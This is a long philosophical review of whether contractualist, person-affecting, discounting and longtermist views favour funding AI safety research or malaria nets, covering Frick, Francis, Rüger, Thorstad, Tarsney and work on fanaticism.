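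Francis finds the vaccine case persuasive but not decisive. An ex post theorist can reply that the vaccine wasn't in the interests of the children who die, even if nobody could have known who they would be. Francis therefore adds his own case, in which 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and anyone whose number comes up will die. We can either stop the lottery or spare another 99 million people a broken finger. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so on an ex post view the fingers don't count. But if only one person, Bill, held a ticket, most people would let us prevent the broken fingers, just as they would let us drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's risk is 1 in 100 million in both cases, yet on the ex post view his claim seems to get stronger when strangers join the lottery.

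Michael Otsuka answers that the strong claim belongs to whoever will die, since that will be a real person even if we can't name them. Francis replies that if Bill is that person, he should have the same strong claim when he is the only one with a ticket. If none of the 99 million has a strong claim, then nobody does. Someone who still thinks the ex post verdict is right can give up the Individualist Restriction, but then needs another reason for refusing to add up headaches. Francis admits that such a reason may exist and challenges ex post theorists to find it.

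Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to repair the ex post view by counting both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they live under. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, is more pessimistic. She argues that many contractualist alternatives to aggregation are themselves forms of aggregation, and that the rest work only in a few odd cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk.

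### When an ex ante view favours a known patient

Ex ante theorists can easily justify the second vaccine, because it gives every child better prospects. They have difficulty with cases like Ted's. In another of Frick's cases, a miner named Jones is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, lowering each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would prevent two deaths in expectation, but Jones has by far the strongest claim ex ante, and Frick would rescue him.

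With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would avert 20 expected deaths. Frick concedes that at some number of miners we should let Jones die, and he gets this result by adding a second principle about people's well-being in general. Francis objects that this principle would have to let 20 unknown miners outweigh Jones without letting headaches outweigh a death. If Frick found such a principle, we would hardly need to compare claims ex ante. Rüger adds that ex post theorists could use the same remedy for their own hard cases, so it gives no reason to prefer the ex ante view.

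Rüger also shows that an ex ante verdict can depend on what we happen to know. A villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes us choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass or at the other 25, which are made of heavy glass. Shooting at the ordinary box kills the person inside. The heavy glass stops the bullets, but the debris permanently disfigures those 25 hostages, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, her claim is the strongest and we must save her.

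Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Letting the villain shoot at that box gives each hostage an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62, and letting him shoot at the others gives 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52. On an ex ante view, we should therefore let the person in the ordinary box die. Francis's rule implies the same, since nobody has an overall claim against the option that gives everyone better prospects. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make such a difference, and he thinks contractualists should look for a better ex post view instead.

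*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) examines a less artificial version of the problem, which public health officials face. Geoffrey Rose's paradox is that we want to save both the greater number and those most at risk, but sometimes we can't do both. John thinks ex ante contractualism fits people's intuitions in many of these cases, but that it may be impossible to make it fit all of them.

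A series of choices can also turn out badly on an ex ante view. Suppose Arthur faces his choice 10,000 times, each time with ten new patients from the same country and a new one-in-a-million danger that research would halve. If he always satisfies the strongest claim, he saves 100,000 patients, or 0.1% of the population. If he always funds research, he lowers each citizen's risk by 10,000 × 1/2,000,000, or 0.5%. Before anyone fell ill, every citizen would have had better prospects if he had always funded research, even though an ex ante theorist would approve each treatment when Arthur paid for it. Someone who holds an ex post view has less reason to worry about this, because there is a 99.5% chance that all 10,000 research donations would have saved nobody.

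### A mosquito net as a small reduction in risk

Malaria nets save many lives, but by GiveWell's figures each net lowers a young Ugandan child's risk of death by only about 0.65 percentage points. If nets work as well in the DRC, where malaria is deadlier but nets wear out sooner, the reduction there is about 0.67 points. A forum estimate of at most about 0.6 points assumes that malaria kills 0.3% of people a year where nets are distributed and that a net removes all of that risk.

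A donor who buys bed nets also lowers a population's risk of death, but the individual risks are largely independent, so she can be practically certain that $1 million spent on nets saves someone.

In Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author argue that contractualists should prefer the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that distributes nets, to work on extinction risks. Their argument has three steps:

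1. A contractualist should prevent a few grave and certain harms before any number of tiny ones.
2. The same holds for probabilities. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. Removing the others' risk would avert two expected deaths, but removing Amy's would avert only half of one. Her claim is still so much stronger that we should probably help her.
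3. Nets lower some people's risk of death by far more than work on extinction lowers anyone's.

The third step depends on the figures. Rethink Priorities mentions a common assumption that such work might reduce the risk of extinction by 1/10,000. Even if that means 0.01 percentage points rather than 1/10,000 of the existing risk, a bed net lowers a Ugandan child's risk of death 65 times as much. Future people's claims are weaker still, because any particular person is extremely unlikely ever to exist. Fischer and his co-author concede that contractualism would favor AI safety work if the risk to people alive now were high enough and the work reduced it enough, though they doubt that most people believe both conditions hold.

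They allow a second exception for fates much worse than death. Lowering one person's chance of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% might matter more than lowering another's chance of dying now from 20% to 10%. They expect AI disasters that lead to such fates to be very unlikely, and think contractualists may have reason to ignore such small chances.

Critics have objected that contractualism doesn't support funding AMF. Amy's risk is 50 times as high as the others', and Rethink Priorities treats that as enough for her claim to win. A patient who will certainly die without treatment has a claim about 150 times as strong as a child's claim to a net, so the argument that puts nets ahead of AI safety should also put Arthur's ten patients ahead of nets. One reply is that people have a weaker claim to expensive help than to cheap help. That may explain why a donor can refuse to spend $100,000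 on a single patient. But a contractualist would still have to explain how cost can weaken a claim so much without adding up the claims of everyone else the money could help.

One critic considered the statistical lives problem a nearly decisive objection, because he knew of no one willing to save one known person and let any number of unknown people die. The defence was that every moral theory has some terrible implication and that Curran had already reached a similar conclusion from the ex post side. This defence is weaker if Francis is right, because his argument is directed at both ex ante and ex post views.

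Another critic pointed out that a society of contractualists might fail to prevent wars or climate change, since no single person's contribution does much for anyone. The strength of this objection depends on whether a contractualist should judge each contribution separately or all of them together.

### A single donation or the whole programme

Suppose a worldwide AI safety programme, funded by five million donations of $10,000 each, would lower everyone's risk of death by 0.5 percentage points. For simplicity, assume that each donation contributes equally to this reduction and that the catastrophe would kill either all 8.2 billion people or nobody.

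| | One donation of $10,000 | The whole programme, $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in each person's risk of death | 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 |
| Expected deaths averted | 8.2 | 41 million |
| Chance that it saves anyone | 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 |
| How many times stronger a Ugandan child's claim to a net is, ex ante | 6.5 million | 1.3 |

On a partially aggregative ex ante view, the donor should buy nets with her $10,000, although they would avert only about 2.4 deaths. But if one foundation held the whole $50 billion, each person's claim to the programme would be nearly as strong as the child's claim to a net, so the claims to the programme could be added together and could outweigh the claims to nets. The people at risk are in the same position in both cases, and only the number of donors who hold the money differs.

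Nets have this problem to a lesser degree. A larger budget for nets mostly protects more children and leaves each child's claim about as strong, whereas a larger budget for AI safety protects the same people and makes each person's claim stronger. Still, how we count matters for nets too. If we judge a whole programme that keeps a Ugandan child under a net from birth to the age of five, it lowers her risk by about 1.6 percentage points. That is two and a half times the reduction from a single net and over three times the reduction from the AI programme.

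It seems most natural to judge people by what they control. A government can decide on a whole programme, but a donor with $10,000 can't make five million others give. If she could claim the whole programme's effect for her own donation, she could justify a useless grant by pointing to the useful grants around it, as Curran warns. But if each donor considers only her own money, all of them may refuse to fund something that a single foundation ought to fund. This is a serious weakness in any view on which a claim stops counting when the reduction in risk is small enough.

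Full aggregation avoids the problem, because five million donations that each avert 8.2 expected deaths are worth as much as a programme that averts 41 million. Francis's rule gives the same totals, since it always counts a risk of death beside a death. But the rule has a similar problem with trivial benefits. Suppose we spare a vast number of people a headache by giving Ted a one-in-a-million risk of death, and we do this a million times. The rule permits each choice if enough people benefit, but together the choices give Ted a 63% chance of dying. If we imposed that risk all at once, the rule would not count the headaches against it.

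### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each theory to three choices. In the first two, Arthur has $1 million, which would pay for his ten patients' treatment, for nets that avert about 240 deaths, or for an AI safety grant that averts 50 expected deaths. The third is Frick's choice between the vaccine that paralyses a leg and the one with a 0.1% risk of death.

| Theory | Treatment or nets | Treatment or AI safety grant | Vaccine |
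|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Nets | Grant | The risky one |
| Ex ante, no aggregation | Treatment | Treatment | The risky one |
| Ex ante, relevant claims add up | Nets, if a 1-in-150 risk of death is relevant to certain death | Treatment | The risky one |
| Ex post, no aggregation | Nets, if the larger group wins when claims are equal | Treatment | The one that paralyses a leg |
| Ex post, relevant claims add up | Nets | Treatment | The risky one, if losing the use of a leg is relevant to death |
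| Francis's rule | Nets | Grant | The risky one |

On all of these theories, Arthur should buy nets rather than fund the grant, because nets avert more expected deaths for his $1 million and each child has a much stronger claim than any of the 100 million citizens. On full aggregation or Francis's rule, he should fund the grant instead if it averted more than 240 expected deaths. On the ex ante anti-aggregative views, he should do so only if he were deciding on a whole programme that lowered each person's risk by roughly as much as a net does, or by more if claims never add up. On the ex post versions, even a programme that large might not be enough, because it would probably save nobody.

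## Whether future lives count, and how long the benefit lasts

AI safety research compares far better with malaria nets if future people also count. With Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low inputs, $100 of AI safety spending averts about 0.008 deaths among people alive today, a third of what malaria nets achieve. If their cautious estimate of the future population counts in full, the same $100 counts as saving 100 lives, about 12,000 times as many. To accept the larger figure, a donor has to believe that it is as bad for a happy person never to exist as for a living person to die, and that humanity can expect to last about a million more years if it survives the danger from AI.

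### Lives that never begin

On the total view, extra well-being counts equally whether it comes from helping existing people or adding new ones. Extinction on this view is bad mainly because future people would never live, and the deaths of everyone now alive account for less than a ten-thousandth of the loss.

The best-known objection to the total view comes from Derek Parfit. Suppose 10 billion people have excellent lives, worth 100 units of well-being each. The total view implies that two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit each, would be better, because the total is twice as high. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It matters here because longtermists also multiply the number of lives by their value to estimate what is at stake. Defenders of the total view reply that nobody can picture two trillion people, so intuitions about them may be unreliable, and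 that the rival views have consequences at least as hard to accept.

On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but no loss to people who never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised this view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A donor who agrees should use the figure of 0.008 deaths per $100, and her case for AI safety research depends on how much the research protects people alive now.

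The hardest problem for the person-affecting view is that energy, climate and AI policies affect who will be born. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste that will poison millions of people in 300 years, almost none of whom would have existed under a different policy. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the policy made none of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view then implies that their suffering is no reason to reject the policy, and few people can accept that.

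The same reasoning applies to an AI-backed dictatorship that lasts for thousands of years, since the people born under it would not have existed without it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even donors who hold a person-affecting view should try to prevent such regimes. Their argument requires a wider version of that view, in which we compare how well off people are in each outcome, whoever they turn out to be.

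A strict person-affecting view also gives us no reason to avoid creating a child who will suffer from birth to death. Many people therefore accept an asymmetry, that we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. This gives us an alarming reason to favor extinction. If one in 1,000 of the 100 trillion future people would be miserable, extinction would prevent 100 billion miserable lives, and only the interests of people alive today would count against it, not the 99.9 trillion happy lives it would also prevent. Supporters of the asymmetry can reply that happy lives may offset miserable ones even though they give us no reason to create anyone. They then have to explain why happiness can offset misery but doesn't count by itself.

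John Broome found a further problem with being neutral about happy lives. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a good life or a child with an excellent life. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one child must be as good as having the other, but the excellent life is clearly better. So neutrality can't mean that having a child and having none are equally good. It might mean that we can't rank the two, but then we can't rank survival against extinction either, as far as future people are concerned.

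Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on benefiting people who might be born. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad mentions that extinction would leave humanity's projects unfinished and end every nation, culture and family. A person-affecting donor could care about these losses, but these reasons don't become a thousand times stronger if the future population is a thousand times larger.

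A donor could also count new lives, but for less than lives saved. If she thinks creating a happy person is worth a hundredth as much as saving someone, $100 spent on AI safety still does about as much good as saving one life on the cautious estimate, 40 times as much as $100 spent on nets. She would prefer nets only if she gave a new life less than about a six-thousandth of the weight of a life saved.

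### Discounting later lives

Some people give later lives less weight, but not zero. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life in *t* years counts 1/1.03*ᵗ* as much as a life today, which is about one nineteenth for a life in 100 years and one in 2.6 million for a life in 500 years. If 10 billion people live in each century, or 100 million for each year, the whole future is worth only 100 million / 0.03 = 3.3 billion present lives, however long humanity lasts. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, $100 of AI safety spending then saves future lives equivalent to about 0.003 present lives, around an eighth of what the same amount spent on nets saves.

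Whether this makes sense depends on the reason for discounting. Economists discount *money* because people will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will do less for them, and because a dollar invested today will grow. Neither reason makes a death in 2126 a smaller loss to the person who dies. Discounting lives themselves requires a pure time preference, the belief that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later.

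Discounting future lives at 3% a year implies that someone living in 1526 should have saved one neighbour rather than 2.6 million people alive today. One defence of discounting is that people may care more about their own generation and their children than about distant strangers. But that would explain a drop in concern over the first few generations better than a discount of 3% a year for ever.

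Discounting future lives for the chance that humanity goes extinct first is much less controversial. If there is a 20% chance of extinction in the next 100 years, a donor should count a life after that at 80% of its full value. This is equivalent to a discount rate of only 0.22% a year. To justify a rate of 3% a year in this way, the donor would have to expect a 95% chance of extinction every century.

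If the risk stays at 20% per century, which gives a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts about one five-billionth as much as a life today. So an opponent of longtermism can discount the far future heavily and still believe that every life matters equally.

### Why a high risk makes survival worth less

Thorstad uses this fact against longtermists who think the risk of extinction is high. He starts with a model from Toby Ord in which each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, the risk of extinction in every century is *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)*ⁱ*, so the expected value of the future is

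***v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r***

Suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and does nothing about later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value and the expected value of everything after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth

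***fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv***

If the extinction risk *r* is twice as high, the project is twice as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is expected to last half as long, so the project's value stays the same. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

With 10 billion lives per century, the model gives these results:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Lives gained by removing a tenth of this century's risk | Lives gained by lowering it by 0.01 percentage points |
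|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 billion | 1 billion | 5 million |
| 1% | 990 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The last column shows why Thorstad thinks pessimism weakens the longtermist case. Removing a percentage point of risk is worth 200 times as much when the total risk is 0.1% as when it is 20%.

In Thorstad's model, $1 billion of AI safety research has to remove 0.0024% of this century's total extinction risk, however large that risk is, to match the 244,000 lives that $1 billion spent on nets would save. If the total risk is 20%, the research has to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 205,000. The required reduction is about 1 in 34,000 if only people alive today count, and 1 in 400 million on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious population estimate. The longtermist case in Thorstad's model is therefore much closer to the case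 from present lives than to Greaves and MacAskill's.

If the total risk is 20% per century, Greaves and MacAskill's risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion is equivalent to saving 500,000 lives. That is 0.05 lives per $100, down from 100 lives per $100. AI safety spending still does about twice as much good as bed nets, rather than 4,000 times as much.

This result rises with the risk from AI and falls with the risk from everything else. If AI accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points and $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk, the money is worth 50 million lives. The case for the research is therefore much stronger for someone who is pessimistic about AI but optimistic about other dangers than for someone who thinks humanity will probably die out soon and AI is one of many possible causes.

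Thorstad tries several assumptions that might make reducing risk more valuable to a pessimist. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries passed, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. But with the same squared growth and a risk of only 0.2%, it is worth almost 50,000 times as much, so growth makes pessimism lower the project's value even more. Without this growth, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is still worth only five ninths as much as the present century.

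### If the danger is temporary

One change does restore the large figures. Many longtermists believe that humanity is living through a time of perils, in which existential risk is high but will fall to a very low level if we survive. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, counting this one, and *q* afterwards. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth

***fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)*ᴺ*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)*ᴺ*⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q***

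The part before the plus sign is what the project gains during the dangerous period, and it is at most one century. The rest is the chance that the project prevents extinction, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, humanity can expect about 10,000 safe centuries, or 10¹⁴ lives. That matches Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, so using their estimate is equivalent to assuming that the danger ends with this century and that later risk is extremely low.

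The table keeps their assumption that $100 lowers this century's risk by 1 in a trillion. It shows how many lives $100 is worth if the total risk is 20% per century until the danger ends:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| 5 centuries | 0.4 | 4 | 41 |
| 10 centuries | 0.2 | 1.4 | 13 |
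| 20 centuries | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 50 centuries | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Nets save 0.025 lives for the same money. AI safety spending does better than nets throughout the table, by a factor that ranges from two to 3,200. Thorstad compares the top and bottom rows to two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die anyway, so that person should make the most of the time left.

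For the large figures, the risk has to fall about 2,000-fold within a few centuries. *High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect this:

- Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad asks how much greater wisdom could achieve. A united world would care about everyone's survival instead of one nation's, but for a country with 5% of the world's population, that would make survival at most 20 times as important.
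- Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. His model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the dangers that most worry pessimists come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which they don't.
- If people settle other planets, one disaster is less likely to kill everyone. This helps most with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

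Thorstad finds Aschenbrenner's argument among the best, but he doesn't think any of the three supports a fall that is fast and large enough.

### What AI would have to do

Thorstad's paper sets aside the argument that matters most for AI safety research, which is that a superintelligent AI doing what people want might end the time of perils by managing every other danger as well. He mentions this in a footnote and says the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in a paper. His doubts about wisdom, wealth and space settlement therefore don't show that AI couldn't end the time of perils.

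For the argument to work, safe AI has to avoid killing us and also protect us from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and weapons that nobody has invented yet. *Critical review of The Precipice* points out that AI accounts for about ten of the 17 percentage points in Ord's estimate of this century's existential risk. If the AI risk disappeared permanently and the other risks stayed the same, humanity would still face a risk of about 7% per century and could expect to survive only about 13 more centuries.

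The protection would also have to last. If the risk fell to zero but returned to 20% for one century in every ten, perhaps because a new technology got past the defences, humanity could expect to survive for about 50 centuries instead of 10,000. Every later AI system, including those built by rivals or copied and altered by criminals, would have to be as trustworthy as the one that made people safe.

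A system or government that could prevent every future catastrophe would also have enormous power over everyone. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of an authoritarian world government, whose control could reduce the value of the future by more than the extra safety adds. So a longtermist who relies on AI to end the danger also needs a reason to think that people could keep the AI's power in check.

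A donor considering AI safety research needs to know how much it raises the chance of safe AI. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51% if the safe future is the same in both cases. In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, one participant asked why longtermists who are pessimistic about making AI safe don't give their money to malaria nets instead. Pessimism is a reason to choose nets only if the research is also less likely to help, or if humanity would still face other serious dangers afterwards.

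### Replies to Thorstad

Longtermists don't have to be confident that the danger is temporary. Suppose a donor gives a 1% chance to a dangerous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. That possibility alone makes $100 of AI safety spending worth 0.8 lives, 32 times as much as the same amount spent on nets. It would be enough to make the research better than nets at any chance above about 1 in 3,200.

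In the comments under Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader argued that the evidence can't justify such a low chance of the risk falling. Humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. If it is high now, the reader thought, it is as likely to fall again as to stay high permanently. Someone else replied that the risk might rise steadily, fluctuate or follow many other patterns, and that people should study the technology instead of guessing at patterns. The first reader conceded part of this, but thought that without such a study, someone could be at most 90% to 99.9% sure that the risk won't fall again.

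Even the upper end of that range leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall in risk, which is above the break-even point of 1 in 3,200. But the reader's estimate covers any return to low risk, while the break-even point applies only to a fall that is both quick and very large. For example, a century of 20% risk might be followed by many centuries at 2%, which would do little for the longtermist case.

Thorstad argues that longtermists can't keep using replies of this kind. In a podcast transcript quoted in the forum discussion about him, he describes his strategy as "shedding zeros". When he raises one doubt, a longtermist says that she can divide her estimate by 100 or even a billion and still reach the same conclusion. He wants her to reduce the estimate for all the doubts together.

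On the cautious population estimate, a few doubts combined can put AI safety spending behind nets. Suppose a donor gives the time of perils a 1% chance, counts a new life as a tenth of a life saved, and thinks the research is a tenth as effective as Greaves and MacAskill assume. Each adjustment alone leaves AI safety spending well ahead of nets, but together they reduce the benefit from 100 lives per $100 to about 0.01, less than half the figure for nets. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives leaves room for far more doubt, but it requires some chance that people settle space or create vast numbers of digital minds.

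Another reader of Thorstad's post objected to the assumption that the risk stays constant, since a larger population should be harder to wipe out. Thorstad replied that in most models humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the risk keeps falling exponentially, and quickly. In fact, a slower fall is enough. Suppose the risk in each century is 20% divided by the square of the century's number, which gives 20% this century, 5% in the next and 2.2% in the one after. Humanity then has a 70% chance of never dying out. But the risk does have to keep falling indefinitely, and longtermists need to explain what would cause that.

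The same reader doubted that future centuries would be worth about as much as this one. If the population rose a thousandfold two centuries from now and stayed at that level, $100 of AI safety spending would be worth about 32 lives even with a constant risk of 20%. A longtermist could therefore rely on the population becoming huge soon rather than on the danger ending, but this is at least as speculative.

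The most forceful reply in the forum discussion came from a commenter called trammell, who argued that Greaves and MacAskill had already refuted Thorstad's paper on the scope of longtermism. Trammell's reason was that a donor can always give to asteroid monitoring, which does more than twice as much long-term good as the best health charity does in the short term. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, though, this is true only if the expected number of future lives is far above 10¹⁴. If humanity faces a constant risk of 20% per century, that number is about 40 billion, and asteroid monitoring does almost no good compared with bed nets. Trammell's reply therefore works only if the large population estimates hold up against Thorstad's other argument.

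### Three corrections to the sums

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published estimates. He begins with Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. For this to hold, the reduction has to give humanity an extra 1-in-100-million chance of surviving the next billion years. Even a total chance that small requires the risk in each of ten million centuries to be less than about 2 in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk around 100,000 times as high. Such a small change in humanity's long-term chances would therefore require an enormous reduction in risk in every century, and people today can't do much about the risk in most of those centuries.

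Thorstad also criticises estimates that consider only one danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 10 billion people. In one of their models, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved, less than the roughly $100 that Thorstad uses as the benchmark for the best health programmes.

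If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because people saved from a pandemic would probably soon die out from something else. The original estimate also assumed that the programme would lower biological risk in every future century. If it works only in this one, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000 at a total risk of 20% per century and $1,800 to $5,000 at 1%. Even the lower range is much more than the health programmes cost. The benefit of AI safety research may also be temporary, since work on today's systems may do nothing to make the next century's systems safer.

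The remaining mistake is Greaves and MacAskill's assumption of 10 billion lives per century. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most developed countries the birth rate has for decades been too low to replace the population. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the world average settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives, $100 of AI safety spending would save an expected 0.03 lives. Counting people alive today raises that to nearly 0.04, only slightly more than $100 spent on bed nets would save.

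Nobody can predict birth rates for thousands of years. Families that want many children might become a larger share of the population, and participants in the forum discussion expect this to eventually reverse the decline in birth rates. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling even in groups with large families, and that children often don't share their parents' wish for a large family. He is probably right that 10 billion lives per century isn't a cautious assumption. But a projection of 30 billion lives in total requires low birth rates to continue until almost nobody is left, and even a small chance that they recover for a long time would greatly raise the expected number.

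Thorstad accepts that digital minds could change the result, since their designers could make them want to multiply. He also points out that if the human population is likely to shrink, encouraging births could do as much for the long-run future as preventing extinction. A longtermist who accepts his demographic argument might therefore have reason to support work on digital minds or family policy instead of today's AI safety research.

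### Later events that cancel the benefit

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models two kinds of event that can end the effect of preventing a catastrophe today. Humanity might survive now and be destroyed later. Or it might be destroyed now, and another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, so that the world has a civilisation anyway.

If these events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that the benefit still exists after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). It therefore shrinks over time just as it would under a discount rate of *r*. When humanity stays on Earth, the expected benefit is roughly

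***p* × *w* / *r***

where *p* is the amount by which the spending raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and *w* is the value of civilisation per year after that.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on health in poor countries, which buys 10,000 QALYs, with spending it on reducing existential risk, which he assumes raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. He bases this figure on a guess that everyone on Earth, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance by one percentage point, and $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour. He sets *w* at 6 billion QALYs per year. In a second version of the model, people begin to settle other stars in a thousand years, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people.

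| Average rate of cancelling events | Benefit compared with health spending if humanity stays on Earth | If it settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 years | 0.00001 times | 0.0003 times |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 0.0001 times | 3 times |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 0.001 times | 33,000 times |
| 1 per million years | 0.01 times | 47 million times |
| 1 per 100 million years | 1.2 times | 450 billion times |

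If humanity stays on Earth, reducing existential risk beats health spending only if events that would cancel the benefit happen less than about once every 83 million years. If humanity settles the stars, once every 7,400 years is rare enough. Thorstad thinks the second figure is too generous, because settlers would stay on a new planet until it became crowded. If each colony grows for a thousand years before anyone moves on, the events have to be about ten times as rare.

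Tarsney deliberately chose a low figure for how much the money reduces existential risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If that reduction translated fully into a higher chance of surviving the next thousand years, reducing existential risk would be better than health spending even if humanity stayed on Earth, as long as cancelling events happened less than once every 170 years. A donor who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's estimate can therefore prefer AI safety research to health spending without expecting a very stable future, while one who accepts Tarsney's would have to expect either extraordinary stability or the settlement of space.

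Nobody knows how often cancelling events happen, and this uncertainty favours the research. Suppose there is a 1% chance both that people settle the stars and that cancelling events happen only once every million years. Even on Tarsney's low estimate, that possibility alone makes the research worth about 470,000 times as much as health spending. In a talk on the paper, Tarsney described longtermism as "mostly robust" to the difficulty of making a lasting difference. But he found that on some reasonable views of the world, its advantage comes mainly from very unlikely futures with enormous populations.

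## Whether to act on very small probabilities and unforeseeable effects

If the benefit of preventing a catastrophe lies mainly in unlikely futures with enormous populations, a donor has to decide how much an unlikely benefit should count. Suppose she can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ people. The gamble saves 10¹⁵ / 10⁹ = 1 million people in expectation, 1,000 times as many as the safe option. Anyone who maximises expected value must therefore gamble, even though the almost certain result is that the 1,000 people die and nobody else is saved.

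Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar choice, between saving 1,000 lives and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. They agree that it seems permissible to save the 1,000. Philosophers use the name fanaticism for the view that such gambles can be worth taking however small the chance. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, defines it more exactly as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some larger benefit that would be better to have at that probability than the smaller one for certain.

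Fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected value theory because it doesn't specify how large the benefit must be. A fanatic could reject a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ people and accept those odds only for a larger number.

### What it costs to refuse the gamble

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years with a 99.9% chance of working. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with a 99.8% chance. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and slightly lowers the chance that the ticket works, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

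There are three ways to respond:

- Accept that the last ticket really is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse one of the trades, however many years the devil adds. They call this timidity.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible, and use a raffle to show that timidity is worse than it looks. The raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid theory might hold that no number of lives would justify lowering that chance to 9.9%. If the organisers change the raffle so that a win usually saves 10,000 people, but one win in 100 saves only 999, that is clearly an improvement. They then change it again, so that a win usually saves 100,000 people and otherwise saves 998. After 1,000 such changes,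 one win in 100 saves nobody and the others save a vast number, so the chance of saving anyone is 9.9%. If every change was an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the gamble even in an extreme form. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson knows that most people would choose the nets, but thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are even harder to believe.

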